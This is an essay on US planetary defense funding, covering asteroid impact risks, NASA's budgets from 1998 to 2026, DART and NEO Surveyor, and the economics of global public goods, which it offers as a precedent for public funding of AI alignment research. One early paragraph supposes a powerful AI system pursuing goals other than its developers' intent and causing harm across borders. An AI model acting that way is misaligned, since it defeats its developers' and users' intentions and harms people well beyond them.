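# Planetary defense funding as a precedent for government spending on global catastrophe

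## Asteroid risk, public goods and how Congress pays for things

Planetary defense is the work of finding and tracking asteroids and comets that could strike the Earth, warning of impacts, and deflecting an object or preparing people for the strike. Near-Earth objects (NEOs) are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them within 1.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. An impact could happen in any country, and a big enough one would harm every country, yet the US government pays for most of the protection. *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, a short history of the agency's asteroid search, credits surveys NASA has funded since 1998 with more than 98 percent of the 30,000-odd NEOs then known. That figure measures discoveries rather than spending, but NASA also ran the only test of a defense. In September 2022 it crashed a spacecraft, the Double Asteroid Redirection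 Test (DART), into the asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) describes planetary defense as an effort "aimed at protecting all nations".

Other governments also contribute. Europe launched its Hera spacecraft in October 2024 to inspect what DART had done to Dimorphos, as Ruitenberg (2024) reported in *Europe launches space mission in defense against city-killer asteroids*. China plans an early-warning system with spacecraft to spot asteroids approaching from the direction of the Sun, according to Jones (2026) in *China announces plan to build early-warning system for dangerous asteroids*. But Hera followed an American test, and the Chinese system is still only planned. It is puzzling that the United States went ahead for so long without waiting for others to share the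 cost.

Asteroid defense is a natural place to look for a precedent for government funding of AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. A powerful system that pursued something else might do harm well outside the country that built it, and developers everywhere could use a published method for preventing this. A government that paid for the research might therefore be protecting countries that paid nothing, and might hold back for that reason. Asteroid defense is a rare case of a government spending money, year after year, to prevent a global catastrophe that no living person has seen. The comparison is limited because asteroids are much easier to count than the ways an AI system can go wrong.

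### What hits the Earth, and how often

Small asteroids vastly outnumber large ones, so most impacts do little damage. In February 2013, an object about 20 meters wide exploded high above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The blast injured more than 1,600 people, mostly through broken glass, and did about $30 million of damage, according to the National Academies' *Finding Hazardous Asteroids Using Infrared and Visible Wavelength Telescopes* (2019). Boslough (2024), in *The threat from cosmic flotsam*, estimates that an airburst of that size happens about once every 50 years. In the table below, the other intervals and the damage entries are based on the National Academies' report. The asteroid counts and the shares found come mainly from NASA's planetary defense strategy (2023), with the auditors' more recent figure for objects of 140 meters.

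| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Likely damage | Estimated number this size or larger | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 m | 50 years | Airburst, broken windows, injuries | Almost 10 million | Under 1% |
| 140 m | 20,000 years | Destruction across a region or a whole country | About 25,000 | About 45% (April 2025) |
| 1 km | 520,000 years | Global effects, many millions dead | About 1,000 | About 95% |
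| 10 km | 120 million years | Mass extinction, humans included | 4 | Nearly all |

These intervals are long-run averages, so 20,000 years without a 140-meter strike would not make one more likely. The damage depends on an object's speed, composition and angle of entry as well as its diameter. Objects too small to ruin a region can still do much more than break windows. An object of perhaps 40 to 60 meters flattened more than 2,000 square kilometers of Siberian forest at Tunguska in 1908. NASA estimates that astronomers have found fewer than 8 percent of the objects of 50 meters or more.

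The 140-meter threshold matters most politically because Congress later made it NASA's target. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) made a new estimate of how often such impacts occur. They drew five million simulated NEOs from a model of the population, ran their orbits forward 150 years and counted three collisions with the Earth. That gives each object about a 4 in a billion chance of hitting in a given year. With some 22,800 real objects of this size, the annual chance of an impact is about 9 in 100,000. Three collisions is a small sample, and one more or one fewer would have changed the estimate to 12 or 6 in 100,000. Two other recent studies arrived at 4 in 100,000. Over a 71-year lifetime, estimates of 4 to 9 in 100,000 per year imply a roughly 0.3 to 0.6 percent chance that such an object strikes somewhere on Earth.

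The number has changed little across the earlier estimates that Nugent and colleagues collected. In 1958, when very few NEOs were known, the astronomer Ernst Öpik put it at 4.6 in 100,000. There are outliers, including a 1997 figure about ten times as high, but the broad agreement suggests that the undiscovered asteroids resemble the discovered ones.

Boslough recounts that Clark Chapman and David Morrison, who published the first probabilistic assessment of the risk in 1994, estimated an average of a few thousand deaths a year, even though there is no direct evidence that an asteroid has ever killed anyone. Nearly all of those expected deaths came from very large impacts, which would each kill a substantial part of humanity. Astronomers therefore began by searching for objects a kilometer or more across, which are also the brightest and easiest to find. They have now found almost all of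 them, none on a collision course, and Boslough puts the remaining average at about 100 deaths a year. The search lowered the estimate without moving any asteroids, and Boslough compares it to looking both ways before crossing the street. The lower figure may overstate the improvement, because newer simulations suggest that smaller asteroids than researchers had assumed could cause a global catastrophe.

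### Why decades of warning matter

A spacecraft can save the Earth from an asteroid by making the asteroid arrive early or late, without having to destroy it. This works because the Earth moves along its orbit by its own diameter about every seven minutes.

However, the available pushes are tiny. DART changed the speed of Dimorphos, which is about 150 meters across, by 2.6 millimeters per second. Suppose a spacecraft changed the speed of an asteroid heading for the middle of the Earth by the same amount, along its direction of travel. The asteroid would drift about 80 kilometers in a year from the speed change alone. The real shift would be around three times that, because a change of speed also changes the time each orbit takes, and the difference builds up with each orbit. At that rate, the asteroid would need some 25 years to move by one Earth radius, about 6,400 kilometers. A heavier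 spacecraft, or several, would reduce that time. Nugent and colleagues speak of years to decades of notice.

Most of the effort goes into telescopes because an impact, unlike an earthquake, can be predicted many years ahead if somebody has found the object and measured its orbit. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Preparedness Strategy for Near-Earth Object Hazards and Planetary Defense* (2023), the US government's plan for the field, puts detection first among its goals. Without years of warning, the main option left is to evacuate. In July 2019 astronomers discovered an asteroid between about 60 and 130 meters wide on the day it flew past Earth, well inside the Moon's orbit.

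### A good that nobody can sell

No company sells protection from asteroids, however much people want it, because a person who doesn't pay is as safe as one who does. *Public Goods and the Tragedy of the Commons*, a chapter of a Macmillan economics textbook, compares paying for asteroid deflection with buying a $100 pair of jeans. A shopper has to pay to get the jeans. If the shopper puts the $100 toward deflecting an asteroid instead, either other people have already given enough to deflect it, or they have given so little that another $100 will not make the difference. Contributing doesn't make the shopper any safer, so the shopper buys the jeans.

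Economists call asteroid deflection a public good because no one can be excluded from the benefit and one person's safety doesn't reduce anyone else's. People can therefore free-ride, enjoying the good while leaving others to pay for it. If enough people do, nobody supplies the good, even when everyone would have been glad to have it. Within a country, the usual remedy is taxation, which makes contributions compulsory.

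A global public good has the same two properties across borders, but the free-riders are governments, and no world treasury can tax them. Asteroid defense fits this description closely. The NASA-funded Minor Planet Center collects asteroid observations from around the world and makes its data public, so a country with no telescopes can use the same orbits as the country that paid for them. Deflecting a one-kilometer asteroid would protect everyone. A 50-meter object would wreck only one place, but nobody knows where until someone finds the object, so every government has a stake in the search.

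The jeans argument implies that each government should wait for the others to pay, but it assumes that each payer is too small to matter. That is true of a shopper with $100 but not of the United States, because most of the search would stop if Washington stopped paying. A rich enough country may find protection worth buying even if it counts only the benefits to itself, and economists sort public goods partly by whether a single capable supplier is enough. The National Academies also point out that an impact elsewhere would still hurt the United States through its environmental, economic and geopolitical effects.

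The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a study that Congress requested, treats asteroid work as a kind of insurance, except that the premiums go entirely toward preventing the disaster. The report does not say how large the premium should be, because that question "requires a political, not a scientific, answer". The United States makes that political decision through the federal budget.

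### How a law becomes money, or doesn't

Under the Constitution, the government can spend only money that Congress has appropriated by law. House and Senate rules divide the work between two kinds of law, authorizations and appropriations (Saturno 2023, *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*). An authorization creates an agency or program, or gives it duties and goals. It may also name a sum that Congress could later provide, but only an appropriation provides the money.

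The President then sends Congress a budget request, a yearly proposal for each agency's spending. The request has no legal force, and Congress can add to it or cut it, but it shows which programs the administration is willing to ask Congress to fund.

The third step is the appropriation, the law that lets an agency spend, usually for a single year. Congress passes regular appropriations for the coming fiscal year and supplemental ones when the money runs short. When the regular appropriations are late, it passes continuing resolutions to keep agencies going, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* explains.

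Finally, the agency draws up an operating plan and sends it to Congress. Congress funds NASA through a few large accounts, one of which covers all of its science. Lawmakers often attach instructions for particular missions, but the plan determines much of what a small program receives. The asteroid search is part of NASA's planetary science division, and the National Academies found that it has had to compete with scientific missions there for money.

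Well over half of federal spending goes to programs, such as the major entitlements, that are funded directly by the laws that authorize them, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process*. NASA, by contrast, depends on a new appropriation every year.

Congress can therefore order a program and leave it unfunded. Saturno writes that Congress may give an authorized program less than the authorization named, or nothing, even where the law said "not less than" a certain amount. The agency is still legally required to carry out the program, but it cannot simply make up the difference with money Congress provided for another purpose, so it may be unable to do what the law requires.

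The George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005 told NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects of 140 meters or more within 15 years. The Act authorized the survey but did not fund it. In August 2009, eWeek's *No Funds Existing for Deadly Asteroid Discovery* reported a National Academies committee's finding that neither Congress nor the administration had sought new appropriations for the survey, and that NASA was supporting the search with money from other programs. The committee's *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* concluded that existing surveys could not meet the goal. A later Academies committee, quoted by SpaceNews, similarly complained that Congress had given NASA the job and "failed to provide specific funding" for it. The deadline passed at the end of 2020. By April 2025 NASA had found about 45 percent of the objects,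 half of what the law required.

The date of an asteroid law is therefore poor evidence of when money arrived. Showing that the law increased spending requires finding the appropriation that followed it and ruling out other reasons Congress or NASA might have had for spending more.

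## What NASA has spent and what the money bought, 1998 to 2026

NASA began a sustained search for near-Earth objects in 1998, on a budget of $3 million to $5 million a year. In 2008, three years after the Survey Act, it was still spending only $3.3 million. The budget reached tens of millions of dollars in the 2010s and nearly $300 million in 2024.

The table below covers selected US fiscal years, which run from October through September. The figures for 2008 to 2019 come from *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019) by Casey Dreier, chief of space policy at The Planetary Society, a membership group that campaigns for space exploration. The 2023 figure comes from the NASA Office of Inspector General, and the 2024 figure from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025). The entries for 2019 and 2026 are the amounts Congress appropriated, which can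 differ slightly from what NASA spent.

| Fiscal year | Planetary defense budget | What it mostly paid for |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2007 | $3–5 million a year | Search from the ground |
| 2008 | $3.3 million | Search from the ground |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | Search from the ground |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | Search from the ground |
| 2019 | About $157 million | DART ($98 million) |
| 2023 | $135.5 million | NEO Surveyor ($90 million) |
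| 2024 | $296.7 million | NEO Surveyor ($255.7 million) |
| 2025 | Probably about $300 million | NEO Surveyor |
| 2026 | About $341 million | NEO Surveyor ($300 million) |

The totals for 2025 and 2026 are partly guesswork. NASA's 2026 budget documents left the 2025 line for planetary defense blank. Congress had funded NASA for all of 2025 through a continuing resolution at its 2024 level, so planetary defense probably received about as much as it had in 2024. For 2026, according to *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026), Congress gave $300 million to NEO Surveyor, the infrared asteroid telescope that NASA is building. The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2025) had earlier described a congressional proposal with the same amount for the telescope and $41 million for the rest of planetary defense. If the $41 million survived the final negotiations, the 2026 total was $341 million.

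The planetary defense budget grew about forty-two-fold between 2008 and 2023, based on a 2023 figure of $137.8 million, which is slightly higher than the auditors' count. By 2024 it was 90 times the 2008 figure, or about 60 times after adjusting for inflation. It was still a small part of NASA's budget, rising from 0.02 percent in 2008 to 0.7 percent in 2019 and 1.2 percent in 2024. The total for all 29 years is roughly $2 billion, using Dreier's projections for 2020 to 2022. NASA received about half of that in the last four of those years.

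### The search itself stopped growing in 2014

Since 2014, most of the new money has gone to two spacecraft, first DART and then NEO Surveyor. The rest of the program, which includes the ground-based search, received $40.5 million in 2014, $35 million in 2018, $59 million in 2019 and $41 million in 2024. Prices rose by about a third over the decade, so the 2024 sum bought roughly a quarter less than the 2014 sum.

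The $41 million pays for more than searching for asteroids. NASA funds the teams that run the main survey telescopes, including the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona and Pan-STARRS in Hawaii. It also pays the Minor Planet Center to collect the observations, and a group at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California to calculate precise orbits and check each one for possible impacts. Other telescopes then have to observe each new object again, because a few nights of data leave its path uncertain. The same budget covers radar measurements, studies of what asteroids are made of, and computer models of the damage an impact would do. Staff at two observatories told the NASA Office of Inspector General that putting off maintenance had affected their ability to find and follow objects. One observatory needed to replace two old cameras.

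The planetary defense budget line also leaves out some spending that helped the program. NASA launched the Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer in 2009 to look for faint stars and galaxies. After that mission ended, the spacecraft hibernated until late 2013, when NASA reactivated it to observe asteroids under the name NEOWISE. It discovered 215 NEOs and measured more than 3,000 before NASA retired it in August 2024. The planetary defense program later paid to operate NEOWISE, but not to build or launch it.

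### What astronomers found

The first survey looked for objects a kilometer or more across, and by 2011 astronomers had found more than 90 percent of them. The work cost little. NASA's asteroid budgets from 1998 through 2010 total between $40 million and $65 million, less than the agency spent on planetary defense in 2018 alone. The cost was low partly because one of the most productive early surveys used telescopes that the Air Force had developed for tracking satellites.

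The 140-meter objects are much harder to find than the one-kilometer ones. An asteroid of that size reflects about one-fiftieth as much sunlight as a one-kilometer asteroid with the same kind of surface, so a telescope can detect it only when it is much closer. There are also about 25 times as many of them. NASA had found 24 percent of them by September 2014 and about 45 percent by April 2025. Over the same period, the number of known NEOs of all sizes rose by more than 26,000, to over 38,000.

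That works out to two percentage points a year for the 140-meter objects. At that pace, NASA would not reach the 90 percent Congress asked for until the late 2040s, more than 25 years after the deadline. Dividing the search budget by the number of 140-meter objects found since 2014 gives a very rough cost of $80,000 to $100,000 each. The true figure is lower, because the same money also paid for finding some 20,000 smaller objects and all the follow-up work.

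These shares are approximate because astronomers can count what they have found but must estimate the total from a sample of the sky, and that estimate changes. Dreier put the share at 40 percent in January 2019, between the auditors' two figures. If all three figures used the same estimate of the total, discoveries would have nearly stalled just as the budget rose sharply. The 40 percent was probably based on a lower estimate.

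NEO Surveyor should speed up the survey. It will detect asteroids' heat rather than reflected sunlight, which makes dark ones easier to find, and it will look closer to the Sun than ground telescopes can. NASA requires the telescope to complete two-thirds of the survey in its first five years and hopes to reach 90 percent within twelve. If it launches in 2028, the latest date NASA has committed to, it would reach 90 percent around 2040. The telescope accounts for most of the money since 2023 and has not yet found anything, so comparing total spending with total discoveries makes the search look more expensive than it has been.

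NASA also has a working warning system, which it lacked in 2014. If an object wider than 10 meters has at least a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth, the agency must notify the White House, Congress and other parts of the government. It did so in January 2025, when an asteroid called 2024 YR4 passed that threshold, with a possible impact on December 22, 2032. In its role as coordinator of an international network of asteroid observers, NASA also alerted the United Nations. After more observations, astronomers concluded by late February that the asteroid had almost no chance of hitting the Earth in the next century. The false alarm was a fair test of the notification procedure, but nobody had to decide whether to launch a spacecraft or evacuate a city.

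### DART

The DART spacecraft weighed about 570 kilograms and carried no explosives. NASA launched it in November 2021, and it struck Dimorphos ten months later at about six kilometers per second.

NASA chose Dimorphos because it is a moon of a larger asteroid, Didymos, which made the result much easier to measure. Asteroids travel around the Sun at tens of kilometers per second, and a change of 2.6 millimeters per second could take years to detect. Dimorphos moved around Didymos at only about 17 centimeters per second, so the same change was 1.5 percent of its speed. A small push along the direction of travel changes the time an orbit takes by about three times the percentage change in speed, or about 4.6 percent in this case.

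Astronomers could time the orbit from the ground because the pair of asteroids dims slightly whenever one passes in front of the other. The head-on collision slowed Dimorphos and dropped it into a smaller orbit, which shortened each trip around by 32 minutes, from 11 hours and 55 minutes to 11 hours and 23 minutes. NASA had set the minimum for success at a change of 73 seconds.

Most of the push on Dimorphos probably came from debris that the impact threw back into space. The recoil pushed the asteroid the other way, much as exhaust pushes a rocket. The total change in momentum was between two and five times what the spacecraft alone would have caused. The range is wide because nobody had measured Dimorphos's mass. A more solid asteroid might throw off less debris, so engineers cannot count on the same extra push next time.

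Dreier's yearly figures for DART add up to about $314 million from 2016 to 2023. Congress had provided roughly half of that by 2019, and the rest was NASA's projection at the time. DART accounts for about 15 percent of everything NASA has spent on planetary defense, and it showed that NASA could hit a small asteroid and move it by a measurable amount. NASA has not tried the other methods on the list, such as towing an asteroid with a spacecraft's gravity or setting off a nuclear explosion near it.

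### The budgets for 2026 and 2027

In May 2025 the White House asked Congress to cut NASA's science budget by 47 percent, from $7.3 billion in 2024 to $3.9 billion in 2026. Planetary defense was one of the few parts of that budget it did not propose to cut. NASA requested $304.2 million for planetary defense, slightly more than the 2024 figure. NEO Surveyor accounted for all of the increase, while the rest of the program would have lost $3 million.

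Congress rejected nearly all of the science cuts and gave NEO Surveyor $33.7 million more than the White House had requested. President Trump signed the bill on January 23, 2026 (The Planetary Society, *Save NASA Science 2025*, 2025).

The White House tried again in April 2026, proposing a 46 percent cut to NASA science for fiscal 2027. NEO Surveyor, which was close to launch and in the most expensive phase of its development, again kept its funding (Dreier, 2026, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*). This time NASA left out what it had spent in earlier years. The House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026), noted that comparisons for individual programs were unavailable. NASA had published its spending plan for fiscal 2025 only that March, almost six months after the year ended, and had not yet published one for 2026.

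Congress has not settled the 2027 budget. In May the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill with at least $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. That is less than the telescope received in 2026 and less than the $305.5 million NASA had projected for 2027 a year earlier. The House bill includes $6 billion for all NASA science. The committee's Senate counterpart proposed $7.43 billion in November, according to Smith (2026), in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*. NASA is running on a continuing resolution that expires on December 11, 2026, and the White House has asked Congress for another lasting until the end of March, according to The Planetary Society's *Save NASA Science Action Hub*.

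### The Apophis mission

Both White House proposals threatened a mission to Apophis, an asteroid about 335 meters across. In April 2029 it will pass within about 32,000 kilometers of the Earth, close enough for people to see it without a telescope. The mission would reuse OSIRIS-REx, the spacecraft that brought samples of the asteroid Bennu back to Earth in 2023 and then stayed in space. Now called OSIRIS-APEX, it could reach Apophis in June 2029. Scientists want to see how the Earth's gravity changes the asteroid as it passes, to learn more about how such objects hold together.

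The White House proposed canceling the mission in its 2026 request, but Congress kept it going with $20 million, Kiraly reports. The White House proposed canceling it again for 2027, and the House committee again moved to protect it. The Senate bill rejects the proposed terminations of science missions as a group. The spacecraft is still on its way, but its 2027 funding depends on unfinished budget negotiations.

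None of this affects the planetary defense totals, because NASA pays for OSIRIS-APEX from another part of its planetary science budget. The planetary defense line in the 2026 request therefore shows a small increase but not the proposal to abandon the Apophis visit.

### The fall after 2027

NASA's 2026 budget documents projected planetary defense spending through 2030. All sums are in millions of dollars.

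| Fiscal year | NEO Surveyor | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (operating plan) | 255.7 | 41.0 | 296.7 |
| 2026 (request) | 266.3 | 38.0 | 304.2 |
| 2027 (projection) | 305.5 | 40.8 | 346.3 |
| 2028 (projection) | 37.1 | 44.0 | 81.0 |
| 2029 (projection) | 33.1 | 51.0 | 84.1 |
| 2030 (projection) | 33.0 | 41.0 | 74.0 |

The projected total falls by more than three-quarters between 2027 and 2028, because NASA will have paid for most of the telescope's construction by then and operating it costs far less. The rest of the program is not cut and stays between $41 million and $51 million. These figures are plans, which Congress can change every year, as it did for 2026.

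The NASA Office of Inspector General nevertheless treated the drop as a warning, because it leaves no money for another planetary defense spacecraft. Scientists have urged NASA to practice sending a probe on short notice past the kind of asteroid most likely to do serious damage, since a government facing a real threat would want to see the asteroid up close before trying to deflect it. They have also suggested more deflection tests and a steady program with a launch every two years.

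The auditors found that managers in NASA's science directorate wanted a detailed long-term plan before they would commit money, while the planetary defense office said it could not write one without knowing how much money to expect. The office had one full-time civil servant in May 2025.

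## The view that protection was worth the price to the United States alone

The simplest explanation for the American program is that protection was worth more to the United States than it cost, and the safety of everyone else was a side effect. Economists have worked out which public goods a single country is likely to supply for this reason, and asteroid defense is a common example.

### Five kinds of global public good

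*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that the supply of a public good is not always the sum of everybody's contributions, as economists had traditionally assumed. Suppose three countries make efforts of 5, 2 and 0. For a "summation" good, such as cutting carbon emissions, the supply is 7, because a ton of carbon counts the same wherever it comes from. For a "weakest-link" good, such as eradicating a disease, the supply equals the smallest effort, 0, because a disease that survives in one country can spread back to the rest. For a "best-shot" good, the supply equals the largest effort, 5, and the smaller efforts add nothing.

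The economist Scott Barrett later sorted global public goods into five types in the book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). The table below condenses Barrett's table, which *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Grace, 2016) reproduces.

| Type | What supply depends on | Example | Do countries need to share costs? | Is an agreement hard to enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or coalition | Asteroid defense | Only if they supply it together | Not normally |
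| Weakest link | The country that does least | Eradicating a disease | Sometimes | Usually |
| Aggregate effort | The total of all efforts | Limiting climate change | Yes | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries holding back from something | Not using nuclear weapons | No | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | No | No, once enough have joined |

Barrett uses "single best effort" for what Hirshleifer calls a best-shot good. Deflecting an asteroid is an example, because one successful spacecraft saves every country and a second would add nothing. Grace, who puts the technical problems of AI safety in the same class, summarizes Barrett as reasoning that at least one country will probably be both able and willing to supply such a good by itself.

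The label fits deflection better than it fits the search. Each new telescope finds some objects that the others missed, and a telescope in Chile can observe while clouds cover Arizona. The search is in that respect an aggregate effort, and other countries can usefully add to it. But one country can still do nearly all of it, as the United States has.

### When one country will pay for everything

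In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett explains when one country might pay alone for a good that countries either get or don't get, such as the deflection of a particular asteroid. If the benefit to the country that gains most is greater than the whole cost, the good will probably be supplied, and that country may well pay for all of it. If that benefit is less than the cost, no country will pay alone. The good may still be worth having, because the combined benefits to all the countries may exceed the cost, but they would have to pool their money.

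Suppose that protection is worth 6 to a large country, 3 to a medium one and 1 to a small one. If protection costs 4, the large country buys it and comes out 2 ahead. The others pay nothing and gain 3 and 1. The large country may resent this, but it would gain nothing if it refused to pay.

If protection costs 8, no country would buy it alone, though it is worth 10 to the three together. They could split the cost in proportion to what each gains, with the large, medium and small countries paying 4.8, 2.4 and 0.8, and all three would benefit. The small country has a good reason to refuse, because the other two value protection at 9 between them and would still gain by buying it. The medium country has less reason to refuse, because the other two value protection at only 7 and would not buy it without a third contributor.

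Barrett's real-world example of a country paying alone is the polio vaccine. Americans developed it for the United States, which had enough to gain to justify the research, and the rest of the world then used it. By contrast, no rich country gains enough from a vaccine against a tropical disease to pay for one out of self-interest. Countries can also pool their money, as they did for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Building it alone probably would not have been worthwhile for any one country, so a group of governments signed a treaty and shared the cost.

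### Two rich countries can each wait for the other

The prediction is less certain when more than one country could pay. Suppose protection costs 4 and is worth 6 to each of two countries. Either country would come out 2 ahead by buying it, but 6 ahead if the other bought it, so each would prefer that the other pay. If both buy it separately, one purchase is wasted, and if both wait, neither is protected.

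This is a game of chicken. It has two stable outcomes. In each, one country pays and the other does not, but the numbers don't determine which one pays. If neither knows what the other will do, they may end up gambling. Paying gives a country 2 for certain, while waiting gives it 6 if the other pays and nothing if it doesn't. The two choices are equally good when the other country has a one-third chance of paying, since a third of 6 is 2. If both countries pay with that probability, the chance that neither does is two-thirds times two-thirds, or 4 in 9. A single country that valued protection at 6 would have bought it for certain, so adding a second rich country has made everybody less safe.

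Hirshleifer therefore concluded that voluntary contributions fall further short for best-shot goods than for ordinary summation goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) by having players contribute in turn. In theory, the first player in a best-shot game should give nothing and leave the other to pay. The results strongly confirmed the prediction that free-riding would be greatest for best-shot goods and least for weakest-link goods.

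Barrett is hopeful about such goods and Hirshleifer is not, but their arguments are compatible. Barrett is considering very different countries, one of which clearly has the most to gain and the means to act. Similar countries have more reason to wait for each other. In 1998 the United States stood out because it had the largest space program and military telescopes that could also find asteroids. The European Union's economy was similar in size, but the European Space Agency (ESA) needed many governments to agree on a mission. As Europe and China become more capable, the situation looks more like the game of chicken.

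Serious asteroid impacts are also so rare that a government takes almost no extra risk by putting off paying until next year, and the same is true the following year.

### Why a lone payer buys too little

A country acting alone has no reason to count the benefits to anyone else. This matters little for a good that must be provided in full or not at all, but an asteroid survey can stop at any point, and finding 90 percent of the dangerous objects costs more than finding 45 percent.

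In the example of three countries that value protection at 6, 3 and 1, the protection, which costs 4, could be only the first stage of a survey. A second stage, which finds smaller asteroids, would also cost 4 but be worth half as much to each country (3, 1.5 and 0.5). The large country would pay for the first stage but not the second, because it would spend 4 to gain 3. The second stage would be worth 5 to the three countries together, so they would miss a net gain of 1. Everyone would be better off than if the large country had done nothing, but the world would still have too little protection.

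The gap could be large. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people and roughly a quarter of its economic output. A government that considered only American lives would ignore about 96 percent of the deaths it might prevent. An article from the Hoover Institution argues that the US government "is almost certainly underinvesting" in ways to deflect or destroy asteroids. The theory predicts underinvestment even by a government that calculates its own interest perfectly.

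It is also much less obvious that a single country would find it worthwhile to pay for protection against unknown asteroids than against a known one. The Japan Times' *Main challenge is how to price carbon* (2007) describes a scenario, similar to the one that opens Barrett's book, in which scientists give an asteroid a 10 percent chance of hitting the Earth within ten years, with catastrophic results. The column concludes that governments would spend whatever it took, and they probably would. But NASA's search budget pays for protection against objects that may not exist. Over ten years, the chance of an impact by an object of 140 meters or more is less than 0.1 percent, and most such impacts would devastate a region rather than the world, so the benefit of paying is far smaller than in the scenario.

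### NASA's 2003 study of costs and benefits

NASA commissioned the most useful early calculation in August 2002, when the search for one-kilometer asteroids was going well and the agency wanted to know whether to look for smaller ones. A team of asteroid and telescope specialists, some from the Department of Defense, wrote the resulting report, NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003).

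The team first estimated that the danger remaining in 2008, after the one-kilometer survey, would average about 300 casualties a year worldwide. Smaller impacts on land accounted for 17 percent of this, tsunamis from ocean impacts for 53 percent, and the global effects of large impacts for 30 percent. The tsunami figure was a stand-in for property damage rather than a count of likely deaths.

The team then simulated different search systems, from one-meter telescopes on the ground to two-meter telescopes in space, allowing for bad weather, moonlight and other obstacles. It recommended finding 90 percent of the potentially hazardous objects larger than 140 meters, the size that Congress wrote into the Survey Act two years later. This would reduce average casualties to fewer than 30 a year. Several systems could do the job within 20 years for $236 million to $397 million, so money rather than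 technology limited the search. The team found that the benefits of each system greatly exceeded its costs.

These benefits went to the whole world, so the study does not show that the survey was worth its price to the United States alone, but a rough calculation can. The survey would have prevented about 270 casualties a year on average. If Americans suffered 4 percent of them, in line with their share of the world's population, about 11 a year would have been American. Governments value each expected death prevented at a sum called the value of a statistical life (VSL). According to Insurance Journal (2017), the US government has used a VSL of $9.1 million or more when judging regulations. If every casualty is counted as a death, the survey would have been worth about $100 million a year to the United States.

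In 2017 prices, which match those used for the VSL, the search would have cost about $310 million to $530 million. It would therefore have repaid the United States within about six years of completion, and a catalog of orbits remains useful for much longer. Later research suggested that asteroids produce weaker tsunamis than the team had assumed. Leaving out tsunamis reduces the American benefit to about $46 million a year, which would still repay the cost of the most expensive system in about 12 years.

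The calculation assumes that a government with decades of warning would prevent the deaths, and it leaves out the cost of doing so. That omission matters less than it might seem, because the government would pay for a deflection only if the survey found an object on a collision course with Earth.

The original one-kilometer survey was a far better bargain. Before it, the estimated toll was a few thousand deaths a year. If the survey reduced that toll by 2,000, a cautious figure, the American share of the reduction would be 80 deaths a year, worth about $700 million a year. NASA's entire asteroid budget from 1998 through 2010 was at most $65 million, so the survey was well worth its cost to the United States even counting only American lives.

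The case is less clear for the current telescope, NEO Surveyor, which has received roughly $900 million since 2023. That is more than the 2003 study's highest estimate, even after inflation. Boslough estimates the remaining danger at about 100 deaths a year worldwide. About 4 of those would be Americans, a loss of $36 million a year at the same VSL. On those figures, the telescope would need at least 25 years to pay for itself in American lives alone. Counting property damage and economic disruption or using a higher VSL would shorten that time, and counting interest would lengthen it. National self-interest may therefore not be enough to explain the expensive search for smaller asteroids, though it easily explains the cheap search for large ones.

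### What other countries have paid for

If the United States was buying protection for itself, other governments could be expected to let it pay, and for a long time they largely did. Marginal Revolution's *Asteroid Deflection as a Public Good* (2009) quotes a National Academies finding that the United States was then the only country with an active, government-sponsored asteroid search.

In 2013 Representative Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican who had sponsored the Survey Act, demanded that other countries help pay. The United States had little means of enforcing this demand. Barrett's chapter explains that a threat to punish free-riders is credible only if the country making it would be better off carrying it out. The United States could have threatened to stop searching, but stopping would have removed its own protection along with everyone else's.

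In December 2016 the European Space Agency's member governments declined to fund the Asteroid Impact Mission (AIM), a spacecraft that would have reached Didymos and Dimorphos before DART and watched the collision from nearby. NASA went ahead with DART anyway, as the theory would predict. The only close-up pictures of the aftermath came from LICIACube, a small Italian spacecraft that had traveled with DART.

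In 2019 the same governments approved a replacement, Hera, for about €363 million (some $400 million), more than the roughly $314 million NASA spent on DART. Hera could no longer watch the collision, but it could measure the mass of Dimorphos and so narrow the estimate of how much flying debris had added to DART's push. Engineers need that figure to predict what a similar spacecraft would do to another asteroid.

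Hera reached Didymos on November 7, 2026, according to *Hera rejoint Didymos* (2026), from the French spaceflight site Rêves d'Espace. The German space agency confirmed the arrival in *Asteroid defence* (DLR, 2026). ESA (2025) had expected Hera to arrive in November, a month earlier than originally planned. ESA scheduled the release of the first close-up images of Dimorphos for November 25, according to *Watch live* (Tingley, 2026).

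Japan has made smaller contributions. It supplied a thermal camera for Hera. It also extended the mission of Hayabusa2, a spacecraft that had brought back samples from one asteroid, to include a visit to a very small one in 2031. Knowing what such objects are made of helps engineers plan a deflection, although Japan built Hayabusa2 for science.

China is planning its own deflection test, in addition to its early-warning system. One spacecraft would hit an asteroid about 30 meters across while another observed the impact. Chinese officials have changed the target and the date more than once.

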